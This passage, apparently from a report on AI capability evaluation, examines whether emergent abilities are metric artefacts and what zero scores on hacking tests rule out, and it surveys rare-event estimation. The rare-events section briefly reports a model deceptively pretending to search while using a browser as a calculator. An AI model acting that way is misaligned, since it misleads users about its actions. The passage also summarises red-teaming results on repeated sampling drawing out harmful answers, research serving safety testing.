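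Wei's hardest cases for the measurement explanation are U-shaped curves, where the score falls over several model sizes and then rises sharply. Exact match can stretch or compress steady progress, but it can't turn an improvement into a decline, because a higher success rate per token always raises the expected score. Some underlying quantity must have worsened before it improved. That later improvement may still have been gradual, but steady improvement plus a harsh metric can't fully explain the results on those tasks.

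In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, one commenter made a related complaint, arguing that researchers had chosen accuracy before they knew how it would change with scale, but had picked edit distance afterwards to make a known jump go away. Another replied that giving credit for nearly correct answers is an obvious idea, and predicted that edit distance and the Brier score would keep showing gradual progress on most tests. The first commenter then asked what these metrics had successfully predicted in the two and a half years since.

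As the critic says, the arithmetic and LaMDA experiments started from tasks already known for their jumps. Choosing a metric in hindsight is enough to explain a past jump, but a safety tester would need to choose the metric in advance, show that it changes steadily across weaker models, and know which value corresponds to success on the real task. The researchers did not attempt this in any of the 2023 experiments.

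### From a few old models to a general claim

Schaeffer and colleagues softened the wording of their central claim during 2023. In the May preprint, they wrote that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the conference version, they wrote that it was "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". Both versions state that language models may still have emergent abilities and that the paper concerns abilities other researchers had already reported. The conference version adds that some of these reported abilities might genuinely appear abruptly while others come from the metric.

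Schaeffer made a stronger claim in public than the experiments support. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, quotes him as saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." The experiments showed in hindsight that performance on a few simple tasks improved gradually, but they didn't forecast the performance of any new language model.

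By November 2026, the modest version of the claim had held up better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the inner workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all.

The language models in these experiments date from 2020 to 2022. Schaeffer and colleagues could not query several models with reported jumps, including PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, because their developers kept them private. None of the experiments involved hacking, biology or any other hazardous task, and the same methods are hard to apply to such tasks. Researchers can count the wrong digits in a sum because it has one correct answer, and they can compare the probabilities of a multiple-choice question's fixed options. But a working attack on a computer system can take many forms. An attempt can closely resemble a known attack and fail, or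 look nothing like it and succeed, so edit distance from a reference answer would be a poor measure of how close a model had come.

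## What does a score of zero rule out?

Testers of hacking and other hazardous skills often have to use pass/fail scoring because they have no usable measure of near misses, and weak models then tend to score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues define a test's resolution as 1 divided by the number of questions. With 20 questions and one attempt at each, the lowest score above zero is 5%, so a model with a true success rate of 1% will usually score zero, as would a model that can never succeed. More attempts at each question reduce the lowest score above zero.

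### The highest success rate that remains possible

Suppose a model makes n independent attempts, each with success rate p, and all of them fail. The chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, the limit is close to 3/n.

| Attempts, all failures | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
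|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 26% | 99% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 97% |
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |

The AI Security Institute allows a model five attempts at a harder hacking challenge. A model that fails all five could still have a success rate of up to 45% on that challenge.

A best guess at the success rate is different from the limit. One common method adds half a success and half a failure to the count, which gives 4.5% after ten failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) uses this estimate for kinds of misbehaviour that never occurred in its samples.

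Testers can pool results from several tasks, but the limit then applies only to the average. Ten failed attempts at each of ten tasks lower the limit on the average success rate to 3%, but the limit for any single task is still 26%. The calculation also assumes that success was possible under the test conditions. If a broken tool or a token limit stops every attempt, running more attempts adds no information about whether the model could succeed without that obstacle.

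Developers' documents don't always contain the numbers this calculation needs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares one zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic's was a count of tasks, with 30 attempts allowed at each. Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once, but the number of attempts ranged from 5 to 30. If a document reports 0% without the number of attempts, the figure may be rounded, and readers can't calculate a limit from it.

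### Why one success in a thousand matters

A low success rate gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance is about 1% for 10 attempts, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000.

A record of nothing but failures is reassuring only about attackers who make far fewer attempts than the testers did. After 1,000 failures, testers still can't rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate that would give an attacker a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 1,000 attempts. To be 95% confident that an attacker's chance is below 10%, testers need about 28 failures for every attempt the attacker can make.

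How far this applies depends on the kind of misuse. Someone attacking software can run a model many times and quickly see which attempt worked. Someone trying to make a pathogen would have to test each set of instructions in a laboratory, which takes time and materials, and might not recognise the correct one.

The average success rate also doesn't show how successes are spread across tasks. If every task in a set has a success rate of 1 in 1,000, an attacker with 1,000 attempts at each can expect to solve 63% of them. If one task in a hundred has a rate of 10% and the rest are impossible, the average is the same but the attacker solves only 1%. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the spread as well as the average. Its formula doesn't account for attackers who use each failure to improve the next attempt,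 so it may understate what a persistent attacker could do.

A score of zero can be almost worthless as evidence against very rare harms. The 2026 paper *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* proves that, for any limit on the number of independent trials, there is a harm rate below which zero harmful results can't count as informative evidence of safety. For example, a model that causes harm once in a million attempts will pass a test of 1,000 attempts 99.9% of the time. A perfectly safe model will always pass, so the test hardly distinguishes the two. A stricter scoring rule that counts borderline outputs as harmful can help, because it raises the rate that testers have to detect.

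### Sampling until the model succeeds

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, looked for these rare successes in small models. Their method, PassUntil, fixes the number of successes instead of the number of attempts. The tester samples answers to a question until r of them pass, and notes the total number of samples, K. The estimated success rate is

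PU = r/K

In practice r was only 1 or 2, and sampling stopped after at most 10,000 answers on programming problems and 100,000 on other tasks. The method therefore lowers the smallest measurable success rate to about 1 in 100,000, but its resolution isn't infinite, despite the paper's title.

The formula gives the maximum likelihood estimate, the rate that makes the observed K most probable. When r is this small, the estimate is too high on average. If the true rate is 1% and r is 1, r/K averages 4.7%, because a lucky early success produces a very large estimate. If r is 2, the average is 1.9%.

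Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, with about 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on code and text. On tasks that ordinary scoring would have recorded as zero, the smallest models had success rates of around 1 in 100,000, and the rates rose steadily with size. One task was Emoji Movie, in which the model names a film from a row of emojis. Researchers had often cited it as an example of an emergent ability.

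The steady rise followed a simple law, the exact-match curve from the measurement explanation. With N as the number of parameters, it is

PU ≈ exp(−cN^(−α))

where c reflects the difficulty of the question and α the speed of improvement. Taking logarithms twice gives a straight line:

log(−log PU) = log c − α log N

The steep part of the curve no longer looks steep when drawn this way. A tester can fit the line to small models and extend it to a larger one. Hu and colleagues forecast the performance of their 2.4-billion-parameter models this way, using only their smaller models. They made one forecast from the average score and another by fitting each question separately. The programming test was HumanEval, a set of 164 automatically checked problems.

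| Test and training data | Measured success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The first question-by-question forecast was the most accurate of four, with an error of 0.05% of the measured value. The Emoji Movie forecast was off by 19%. Some of the first forecast's precision is probably luck, because even 10,000 samples per problem could leave a sampling error several times larger than the gap between 5.990% and 5.987%. That forecast also extrapolated only from 1.5 billion to 2.4 billion parameters, a much smaller increase than the one between the two largest GPT-3 models in the arithmetic experiments.

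On one HumanEval problem, the three smallest models never succeeded, and the next three succeeded 0.06%, 0.19% and 0.81% of the time. Where there were too few successes to fit a line, the researchers' forecast also used the loss on the correct answer to help estimate the success rate. That is possible for a programming problem with a known solution, but harder for an attack that could take many forms.

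Even so, this is the kind of evidence Wei asked for in his reply to the measurement explanation. The researchers used smaller models to forecast the pass/fail score itself, on tasks where those models seemed to have almost no ability.

### Curves that are smooth but accelerate

The same experiments also produced evidence against purely gradual improvement. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks that require the model to infer an unusual rule from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, the plot of log(−log PU) against log N bent downwards instead of following the straight line predicted by the law. Success rates rose smoothly, but increasingly faster than the law predicts, which the paper calls "accelerated emergence". On the other three tasks, one or both of the two smallest models had no successes in 100,000 samples, so the start of the curve could not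 be measured.

Multiplying success rates across steps doesn't explain the acceleration. If each step i follows the law with its own difficulty cᵢ and speed αᵢ, the whole task gives

log(−log PU) = log(Σ cᵢN^(−αᵢ))

Hu and colleagues prove that this is a straight line if all steps improve at the same speed and bends the opposite way otherwise. The faster-improving steps speed up progress at first, but the slowest step later limits it. The multi-step explanation can account for a sharp rise on an ordinary graph, since the straight-line law also produces one, but not for growth that outpaces the law, unless one of the steps is itself accelerating.

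They propose instead that a model contains several circuits, parts of the network that each perform a particular computation, and that the most successful circuit determines the result. A circuit that starts far behind but improves quickly will eventually overtake the others, and the curve bends at that point.

This could make a forecast much too low, as an invented example shows. Suppose one circuit's success rate is 1 in 100,000 at 100 million parameters and about 1 in 9,000 at 1 billion. Extending the line gives 0.3% at 100 billion. Suppose a second circuit has an α of 0.5 instead of 0.1, and succeeds 1 time in 2 million at 1 billion parameters. Testers would have almost no chance of noticing it there among the first circuit's successes, but at 100 billion parameters it succeeds 23% of the time.

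The evidence for competing circuits is weak. A two-circuit curve matched the data better than a straight line, but it has four adjustable numbers instead of two and was fitted to at most seven models. Hu and colleagues call their check of the hypothesis "superficial", and they didn't look for the circuits inside the models.

Differences in difficulty between questions could also bend the curve. Each task had only 20 questions, and the researchers fitted the average on the assumption that the questions were similarly difficult. If they weren't, the average could accelerate even if every question followed the law. A few easy questions would account for most of the early successes and then have little room to improve, and the average would rise faster once models began to solve the harder ones. Fitting the questions separately, as in the HumanEval forecast, would help to test this.

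Whatever the cause, better resolution didn't make performance on these five tasks easy to forecast. The researchers fitted the accelerating curves to results they already had, and they say that predicting performance on such tasks is still a long way off.

### When guessing succeeds

On a multiple-choice test, the floor is the score a model would get by guessing, which is 25% with four options. PassUntil doesn't work on such a test because a model guessing at random will pass after about four samples, which hides any small amount of real skill.

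More questions can reveal the skill, but testers need far more of them than on a test with a floor of zero, because any single correct answer could be a guess. Suppose a model knows 5% of the answers and guesses the rest, so its expected score is 28.75%. Testers need about 850 questions for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from pure guessing at the usual 5% significance level. When guessing never works, a single success proves some ability, and a model with a 5% success rate has an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in just 32 attempts. At 1% instead of 5%, the numbers rise to about 21,000 questions and 160 attempts.

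A model can match the right answer by luck even when a question has no list of options. Hu and colleagues removed 9 of 50 Emoji Movie questions because the film titles were common words such as "it", which models of every size produced by accident. The hidden string in a capture-the-flag challenge is practically impossible to guess, so repeated sampling suits hacking tests much better than multiple-choice virology tests.

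### Can testers estimate rare events with fewer samples?

Direct sampling of rare events takes a lot of compute. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reliable estimate of an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 may take about a million samples. The AI Security Institute's harder challenges use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, so 1,000 attempts could use 50 billion tokens. Since 2025, several groups have looked for methods that need less compute, mostly to estimate how often a model misbehaves rather than how often it succeeds at a difficult task.

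Ordinary conversations are easy to sample in large numbers. After the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues checked about 700,000 of them for new kinds of misbehaviour. They calculated that they would very probably detect any kind that occurred in at least 0.003% of conversations. This threshold is nearly seven times the simple 3/n limit because they counted on the audit to notice a problem only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample, and because they allowed for up to ten new kinds.

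An upper limit calculated from the number of samples doesn't account for differences between the test and real use, however large the sample. Before judging GPT-5.4's real conversations, the team estimated how often it would misbehave by having it answer messages from older conversations. The estimate for one deceptive behaviour, using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times the estimate, mainly because the simulated environment didn't match the real one.

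Another approach is to extrapolate from the cases that come closest to success. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) estimated the probability that each of a few hundred requests would draw out a harmful answer, then extended the trend in the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest probability among many more requests. When 900 requests were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Most of these tests read the probability of a fixed harmful answer directly from the model, without waiting for the model to produce it. The method assumes that later requests resemble the tested ones, but a determined attacker has good reason to send different ones.

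Kazdan and colleagues extrapolate from counted successes instead. They fit a curve to the spread of success rates across problems and give the most attempts to the problems with the fewest successes. On mathematics, programming and harmful requests, this method predicted the results of up to 1,000 attempts per problem better than earlier methods, one of which could forecast success rates above 100%. But they couldn't check success rates below 1 in 10,000, and if a model fails every attempt on every problem, there are no successes from which to estimate the spread.

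Testers can also make the rare event more common and then correct for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), the researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. They sampled from the altered model and weighted each answer by its probability in the original model relative to the altered one, so an answer that the alteration made ten times as likely counted for a tenth as much. The method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

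Direct sampling in that study shows that a single attempt can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests when asked once, and to 74.0% of them at least once in 10,000 samples. Rephrasing one request also raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

An automatic judge scored these answers, and its mistakes also add up. If it wrongly flagged just 1 harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests. Another model, Olmo-3-7B, reached only 17.9%, which suggests that false alarms don't explain most of Llama's result. The method needs access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering. It would also be hard to adapt to dangerous skills. Researchers can make a model more likely to give an answer it can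 already produce, but it is much less clear how to make one succeed more often at a task it can barely do.

Liu and colleagues keep the model as it is and change how they sample its answers. They pause a batch of answers partway through, copy the ones that seem to be heading towards the rare event and drop some of the others. Each copy carries a smaller weight, which keeps the final estimate correct on average. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) splits the event into stages. It estimates how often an answer passes a modest length, then how often such answers pass a greater one, and multiplies the results. The paper estimates the probability of runaway answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the models' internals. The prompts were artificial, so the figures don't estimate how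 often users would see such answers.

These methods can also wrongly return zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that some estimators return exactly zero for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, because the search never finds an input that triggers them. Their alternative divides the event into stages using the model's internal activity, but they tested it only on very small models.

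Splitting a rare event into stages requires a measure of how close a failed attempt came. For runaway text, the length of the answer is such a measure, but a hacking challenge scored only on whether the model found the hidden string doesn't provide one.

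## Do some gains stay abrupt on continuous metrics?

In several experiments, the jump in an ability remains when researchers score the same models with a continuous metric on enough items, which suggests that pass/fail scoring alone didn't cause it. Du, Zeng and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models from scratch and compared them by pre-training loss instead of size.

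### A turning point at the same pre-training loss

A model's size is a poor guide to what it has learned. LLaMA-13B outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, because it had more and better data. Du and colleagues kept the data and basic design fixed, and varied the number of parameters (from 300 million to 32 billion) and the amount of training. They tested the models on 12 datasets, six in English and six in Chinese.

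Their main results come from three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, which gives roughly 60 to 70 test points per model. Plotted against pre-training loss, the scores from all three models fell on the same curve for each dataset. On eight datasets, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. On these, scores stayed at chance or near zero until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise.

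To test whether the metric caused the turning point, the researchers rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. The turning point remained under both.

The probability result is the stronger of the two. Each of the four options is correct equally often on these tests, so a model that ignores the question assigns the correct option a probability of 25% on average, however it divides its probability. So an average that stays at 25% is good evidence that the model knows very little about the answers overall.

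The Brier score is harder to interpret because it was already improving before the loss reached 2.2. For a model that ignores the question and gives fixed probabilities qᵢ to the four options, the average is

Brier score = 0.5 + Σ qᵢ²

A model that always answers A with full confidence gets a Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% gets 0.75 (lower is better). A model can halve its score by becoming less confident in its guesses, without learning any answers. Before the turning point, the models did no better than 0.75, so Du and colleagues don't count the early improvement as progress on the task.

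They make the same objection to the 2023 LaMDA experiment, in which jumps disappeared under the Brier score. The objection depends on the published scores being averages over the options, in which case guessing would score 0.25 on a task with two options and 0.16 on one with five. By that standard, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing, so the smooth improvement among the smaller ones wasn't progress on the tasks. If so, the LaMDA curves are much weaker evidence of gradual learning than they appeared to be.

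After the turning point, scores climb gradually as the loss falls. In Du and colleagues' formula, performance stays at chance while the loss is above a threshold and rises steadily once the loss is below it. The slope changes abruptly but the score doesn't have to, so the curve bends more than it jumps. A tester who checked a model often during training would catch the ability while the model was still barely better than guessing. Wei's objection still applies, because the tester couldn't tell from the flat stretch beforehand when the climb would start.

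The study used 12 datasets, but its evidence for the turning point comes from only three training runs, because the 28 smaller models, trained on at most 500 billion tokens, stayed near chance on all four tasks. The researchers also didn't rescore GSM8K with a continuous metric. Its problems take several steps and the grader checks only the final answer, so multiplying the success rates of the steps could still explain the flat start. Pre-training loss also depends on the training text and how the developer splits it into tokens, so other developers can't use 2.2 as a threshold for their own models.

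### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

An average that stays flat doesn't prove that nothing is changing on individual questions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models from 19 families and sorted MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. They scored each answer as

score = −(1 − p)²

where p is the correct option's share of the probability that the model gives to the available options. A perfect answer scores 0, and an even split between four options scores −0.56.

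Overall MMLU accuracy hardly changed until training compute reached about 3 × 10²² operations, then rose sharply. Below that point, as compute increased, scores on the hardest questions fell and later recovered, while scores on the easiest rose and then fell back. These trends roughly cancelled out. Overall accuracy began its sharp rise at about the point where scores on the easiest questions started rising again. Wu and Lo found similar patterns, some of them weak, on five BIG-Bench tasks with known jumps, but not on three tasks where performance improves steadily.

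They suggest that hard questions contain a trap that models learn to fall into before they learn to avoid it. One MMLU question asks where heat *doesn't* flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave an average of 29% to the option that would be right without the "doesn't" and 18% to the correct one.

Sorting the questions by difficulty probably exaggerates the contrast between the easy and hard groups, because Wu and Lo defined difficulty by the small models' own scores. If those models share a bias, such as favouring one answer letter, the questions that suit it end up in the easy group and the rest in the hard group. If the bias then strengthens with model size before disappearing, scores on the two groups will move in opposite directions even if the models' knowledge doesn't change.

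Some of Wu and Lo's examples fit this explanation. They come from three Pythia models trained on the same data, with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters. On one easy question, the probability of the correct answer went from 20% to 72% and then to 26%. On one hard question, it went from 48% to 6% and then to 29%. The largest model was close to chance on both.

Wu and Lo also tried to predict the rise from models below the take-off point. They fitted one polynomial to the easiest third of the questions and another to the hardest third, extended both, and converted the average into accuracy. On MMLU this predicted the rise, which the usual S-shaped fit missed. But they had picked the take-off point by eye from the full curve and chosen polynomials to suit the pattern they had already seen. More flexible polynomials predicted badly. One version also failed on MMLU when they left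 out models between about 2 × 10²² and 3 × 10²² operations. A developer who didn't know the outcome would have had little reason to choose the version that worked.

Cancelling trends could explain why a curve is flat at first, but they don't show whether the later rise is abrupt. On Wu and Lo's continuous score, the rise stayed sharp for MMLU and BIG-Bench arithmetic but became smooth for a set of questions in Persian.

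### Probability that moves between wrong answers

A continuous multiple-choice score can still change when a model assigns different probabilities to the wrong options. This is why Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found such scores harder to predict than the raw probability of the correct answer, across five model families and a dozen benchmarks.

These fluctuations don't average out over thousands of questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the mark only if one of them is close in probability to the correct one. The average probability of the wrong options is therefore little help to a forecaster, who would need a separate prediction for every option on every question.

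Schaeffer and colleagues give some reason to think the probabilities models assign to wrong options might be predictable, since they usually rise along with the probability of the correct option as compute increases. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the team didn't try to predict them.

In an appendix, Wu and Lo left out the rescaling to check whether the jumps remained. On arithmetic and the Persian questions, the sharp rise disappeared and performance became easier to forecast. On MMLU, the score still stayed flat and then rose sharply. Probability moving between options may therefore explain the arithmetic jump that remained on their first continuous score, but it doesn't explain the one on MMLU.

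But raw probability followed accuracy less closely, especially on the Persian questions. On the hardest questions in those two tasks, models gave almost no probability to any of the options, so the raw score stayed near its minimum whether a model was guessing or firmly preferred a wrong answer.

Wu and Lo's models differ in training data and design as well as compute, so better data may explain part of the steepness they found. Du and colleagues held the data constant and still found a change of slope on MMLU, which makes MMLU the best-supported case. Performance climbed gradually after that change, so the sharper rise across Wu and Lo's mixed set of models is not a reliable measure of how fast one developer's models would improve.

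### Models that differ only in the random seed

The random seed determines the numbers a network starts with and the order of its training data. Developers usually train only one model at each size because training is expensive, so most graphs of performance against size don't show how much the results depend on the seed.

For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, researchers at Harvard trained 200 small models at each of several sizes to add numbers, changing only the random seed within each size. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

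Scoring such long answers by exact match could create this split by itself, so the researchers also used a continuous metric. For each sum, they took the largest loss on any single token of the correct answer, then averaged these losses over all the sums. One wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong, and averaging over every digit would have hidden it. The two groups were still present on this metric.

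This can make a gradual change look like a jump. In the invented example below, successful models score 90% and failed ones score 2%, and each step up in size raises the share of seeds that succeed.

| Model size | Seeds that succeed | Average over all seeds | One seed at each size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11% | 2% |
| 2 | 30% | 28% | 2% |
| 3 | 50% | 46% | 90% |
| 4 | 70% | 64% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

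The average rises by about 18 points at every step. A developer who trains one model per size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 2% to 90%, and a 41% chance of seeing the score fall back at least once. In either case, the developer's graph would not show that the odds of a high score rise steadily with size.

In the addition experiment, the share of successful seeds and their average score both rose mostly gradually with size, except among the smallest networks. No seed succeeded with very small networks, and highly successful models first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer (attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens). That looks like a real minimum size for the skill. Most seeds needed a larger network, so an experiment with one seed per size would probably have put the minimum too high.

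A similar effect can produce a U-shaped curve, which Wei had treated as hard to explain as a measurement effect. On a counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as networks got wider. The dip occurred because fewer seeds learned the task over part of the range, even though the models that did learn it kept improving with width.

These are toy models. Training hundreds of large models from scratch would cost too much, so the researchers approximated this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random numbers, then trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions. They repeated this with 80 seeds for each mixture. With 5% practice questions, most models scored close to zero on MMLU. With 10%, they split into one group near zero and another at 25% or above. This split also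 appeared in the loss on the MMLU answers, but not in the loss on the training text. With more than 20%, all 80 models scored around chance or better.

Guessing would score 25%, so this split mostly separates models that gave valid multiple-choice answers from models that didn't. The researchers think learning the answer format drives MMLU's jumps more generally. Du and colleagues' results suggest this isn't the full explanation, because scores on their reading-comprehension test rose from the start even though it used a similar multiple-choice prompt. Du and colleagues suspect MMLU is harder.

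The seed may also matter less in ordinary pre-training than in these experiments. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, van der Wal and colleagues found in 2025 that abilities generally appeared at similar stages in language models with different seeds, although a few runs differed substantially.

### Sudden changes within one training run

The loss on a particular task may fall abruptly even when average loss falls smoothly. The measurement explanation assumes that both fall smoothly. Suppose a skill affects one token in 10,000, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 2. The average loss then falls by 0.0002, too little to notice on a graph. A model could learn thousands of such skills abruptly, at different times, and its average loss would still look smooth. Michaud and colleagues proposed a theory of this kind in 2023.

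Recent work has looked for these hidden steps by following the loss on individual examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how Kangaslahti and colleagues did this in 2026 by grouping training examples whose losses had changed in similar ways. Some groups corresponded to a recognisable concept that the model learned abruptly, with no matching sudden drop in the average loss. Loss is a continuous metric, so pass/fail scoring can't have produced these abrupt gains.

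A search through many loss curves will also find some sudden drops by chance, so it matters whether they recur across training runs. In 2024, Chang and colleagues tracked the loss on one million tokens of text kept out of training, across five separate runs. The loss on individual tokens rose and fell suddenly at consistent points from run to run. This is hard to explain as noise, though a sudden change in the prediction of one token is much smaller than a new ability.

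The best-understood case involves induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that what followed it will follow again. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model gained from more context by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. The gain increased sharply between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, while induction heads were forming, but the average loss showed only a small bump.

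Olsson and colleagues also tested whether the heads caused the change. They altered the network so that an induction head could form within a single layer. One-layer models then learned to use context in a way that unaltered ones never did, and in deeper models the change came earlier. This is stronger evidence of causation than a match in timing. It also shows that a network can acquire a real mechanism over a short part of training.

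A model's behaviour can change abruptly even when the changes inside the network are gradual. In controlled experiments from 2024, Singh and colleagues found that many attention heads developed induction-like behaviour gradually, and that their contributions added up to a sharp change in the whole model. Grokking has a similar explanation. On modular addition, the part of the network that computes the right answer grows steadily while test accuracy is still near chance. Accuracy jumps only when that part replaces the memorised answers.

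Researchers have also reported such delays in language learning. Zucchet and colleagues found in 2025 that the connections for recalling facts formed during a plateau, after which factual accuracy improved quickly. In principle, a developer could detect this internal change before the ability appeared.

Some reported transitions are much less convincing. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Its vocabulary changed at a distinct point that wasn't visible in the loss curve. They present this as more than an effect of the metric, but one of their measures counts correctly spelled words, and a word is correct only if every character is right. Steady improvement per character could make that count rise sharply, as steady improvement per digit does for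 exact-match accuracy on long sums.

### Would the jumps survive if researchers tested more models?

The turning point that Du and colleagues found probably does stay abrupt on continuous metrics. They had dozens of copies from each of the three long training runs, so the turning point isn't caused by a gap between neighbouring models. Testing more copies would show the climb in more detail and might move its starting point a little, since even 14,042 questions can't reliably distinguish a model that knows 1% of the answers from one that is guessing.

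The sharp rise in MMLU scores across Wu and Lo's mixed set of models would probably be less steep if one developer trained a closely spaced series of models on the same data. In their arithmetic and Persian results, the raw probability of the correct answer already rises smoothly with the existing models.

In the seed experiments, adding more model sizes with one seed each would only show more points switching between the two groups. Adding more seeds at each size would make the average smooth over most of the range, but each individual model would still either have the skill or lack it. A developer who can afford only one large training run therefore can't remove the uncertainty by plotting averages, and can at best estimate the probability that the model will have the skill.

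Whether a change during a training run looks instantaneous depends on how often the developer saves a copy of the model. Induction heads formed over about 2.5 billion tokens. Du and colleagues saved a copy every 43 billion tokens, so the whole change would have happened before their first test. More frequent copies would show a steep slope instead of a step, but finer measurement does not remove the slope. It also does not remove the accelerating curves that Hu and colleagues measured with repeated sampling.

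None of these experiments tested a hazardous skill, and their training runs were small by 2026 standards. The experiments also mostly concern pre-training, which is only one source of recent progress. Du and colleagues say there is no guarantee that larger models will show new turning points.

Forecasting is less advanced than detection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that nearly all the internal warning signs come from studies in which researchers already knew when the ability had appeared and looked for earlier changes. A method from Snell and colleagues (2024) comes closer to a usable forecast. Extra training on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than usual. By varying the amount of extra training, they estimated when the ability would appear without it, and could predict this for models with up to four times the compute. That range is smaller than the gap between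 the two largest GPT-3 models, which differed in compute by a factor of about 13.

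## If only complete success causes harm, what does partial credit tell us?

Partial credit measures how far a failed attempt got, but an attack that stops short of its goal may do no damage. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, one commenter argued that an AI able to do 90% of the work of designing a pathogen could be harmless, while one able to do all of it would be deadly. If so, replacing a pass/fail score with a smooth one doesn't remove the jump in harm. The commenter still wanted researchers to look for continuous metrics, because one that rises along with a dangerous ability could give warning of it.

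Other commenters argued about whether such a warning is possible. One objected that nobody knows how low a model's prediction error has to fall before the model can develop new pathogens, so a smooth error curve is of little use. Another replied that if a test measures hacking ability well and models' scores on it rise predictably, a developer can estimate how large a model must be to reach a given level before anyone builds one that large.

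In the forecast Wei described, a researcher would take the loss and accuracy of several small models, predict the loss of a larger one, and convert that prediction into an exact-match score. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the abilities were still unpredictable because Schaeffer and colleagues hadn't explained how to tell which metrics would improve abruptly, or when.

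Both sides could settle the matter by testing whether partial progress in earlier models predicts complete success in later ones. This test works only if the partial score changes steadily from model to model and testers know which partial score corresponds to complete success.

Barak (2023), in the blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares the problem to learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height an athlete can jump grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. A coach can forecast the first clean jump because the height of the bar is known. Barak argues that many real tasks are harder to forecast because they require several things to go right together, and people may not know how to break a task into simpler, predictable parts until somebody has solved it.

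### Does harm require the AI to finish the job?

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) quantifies the all-or-nothing view with nine models of cyberattacks. Each model estimates the expected damage per year from four quantities: the number of attackers, how often each one attempts an attack, the probability that the steps of an attack succeed, and the damage from a successful attack. An attack that fails at the last step adds nothing to the estimated damage.

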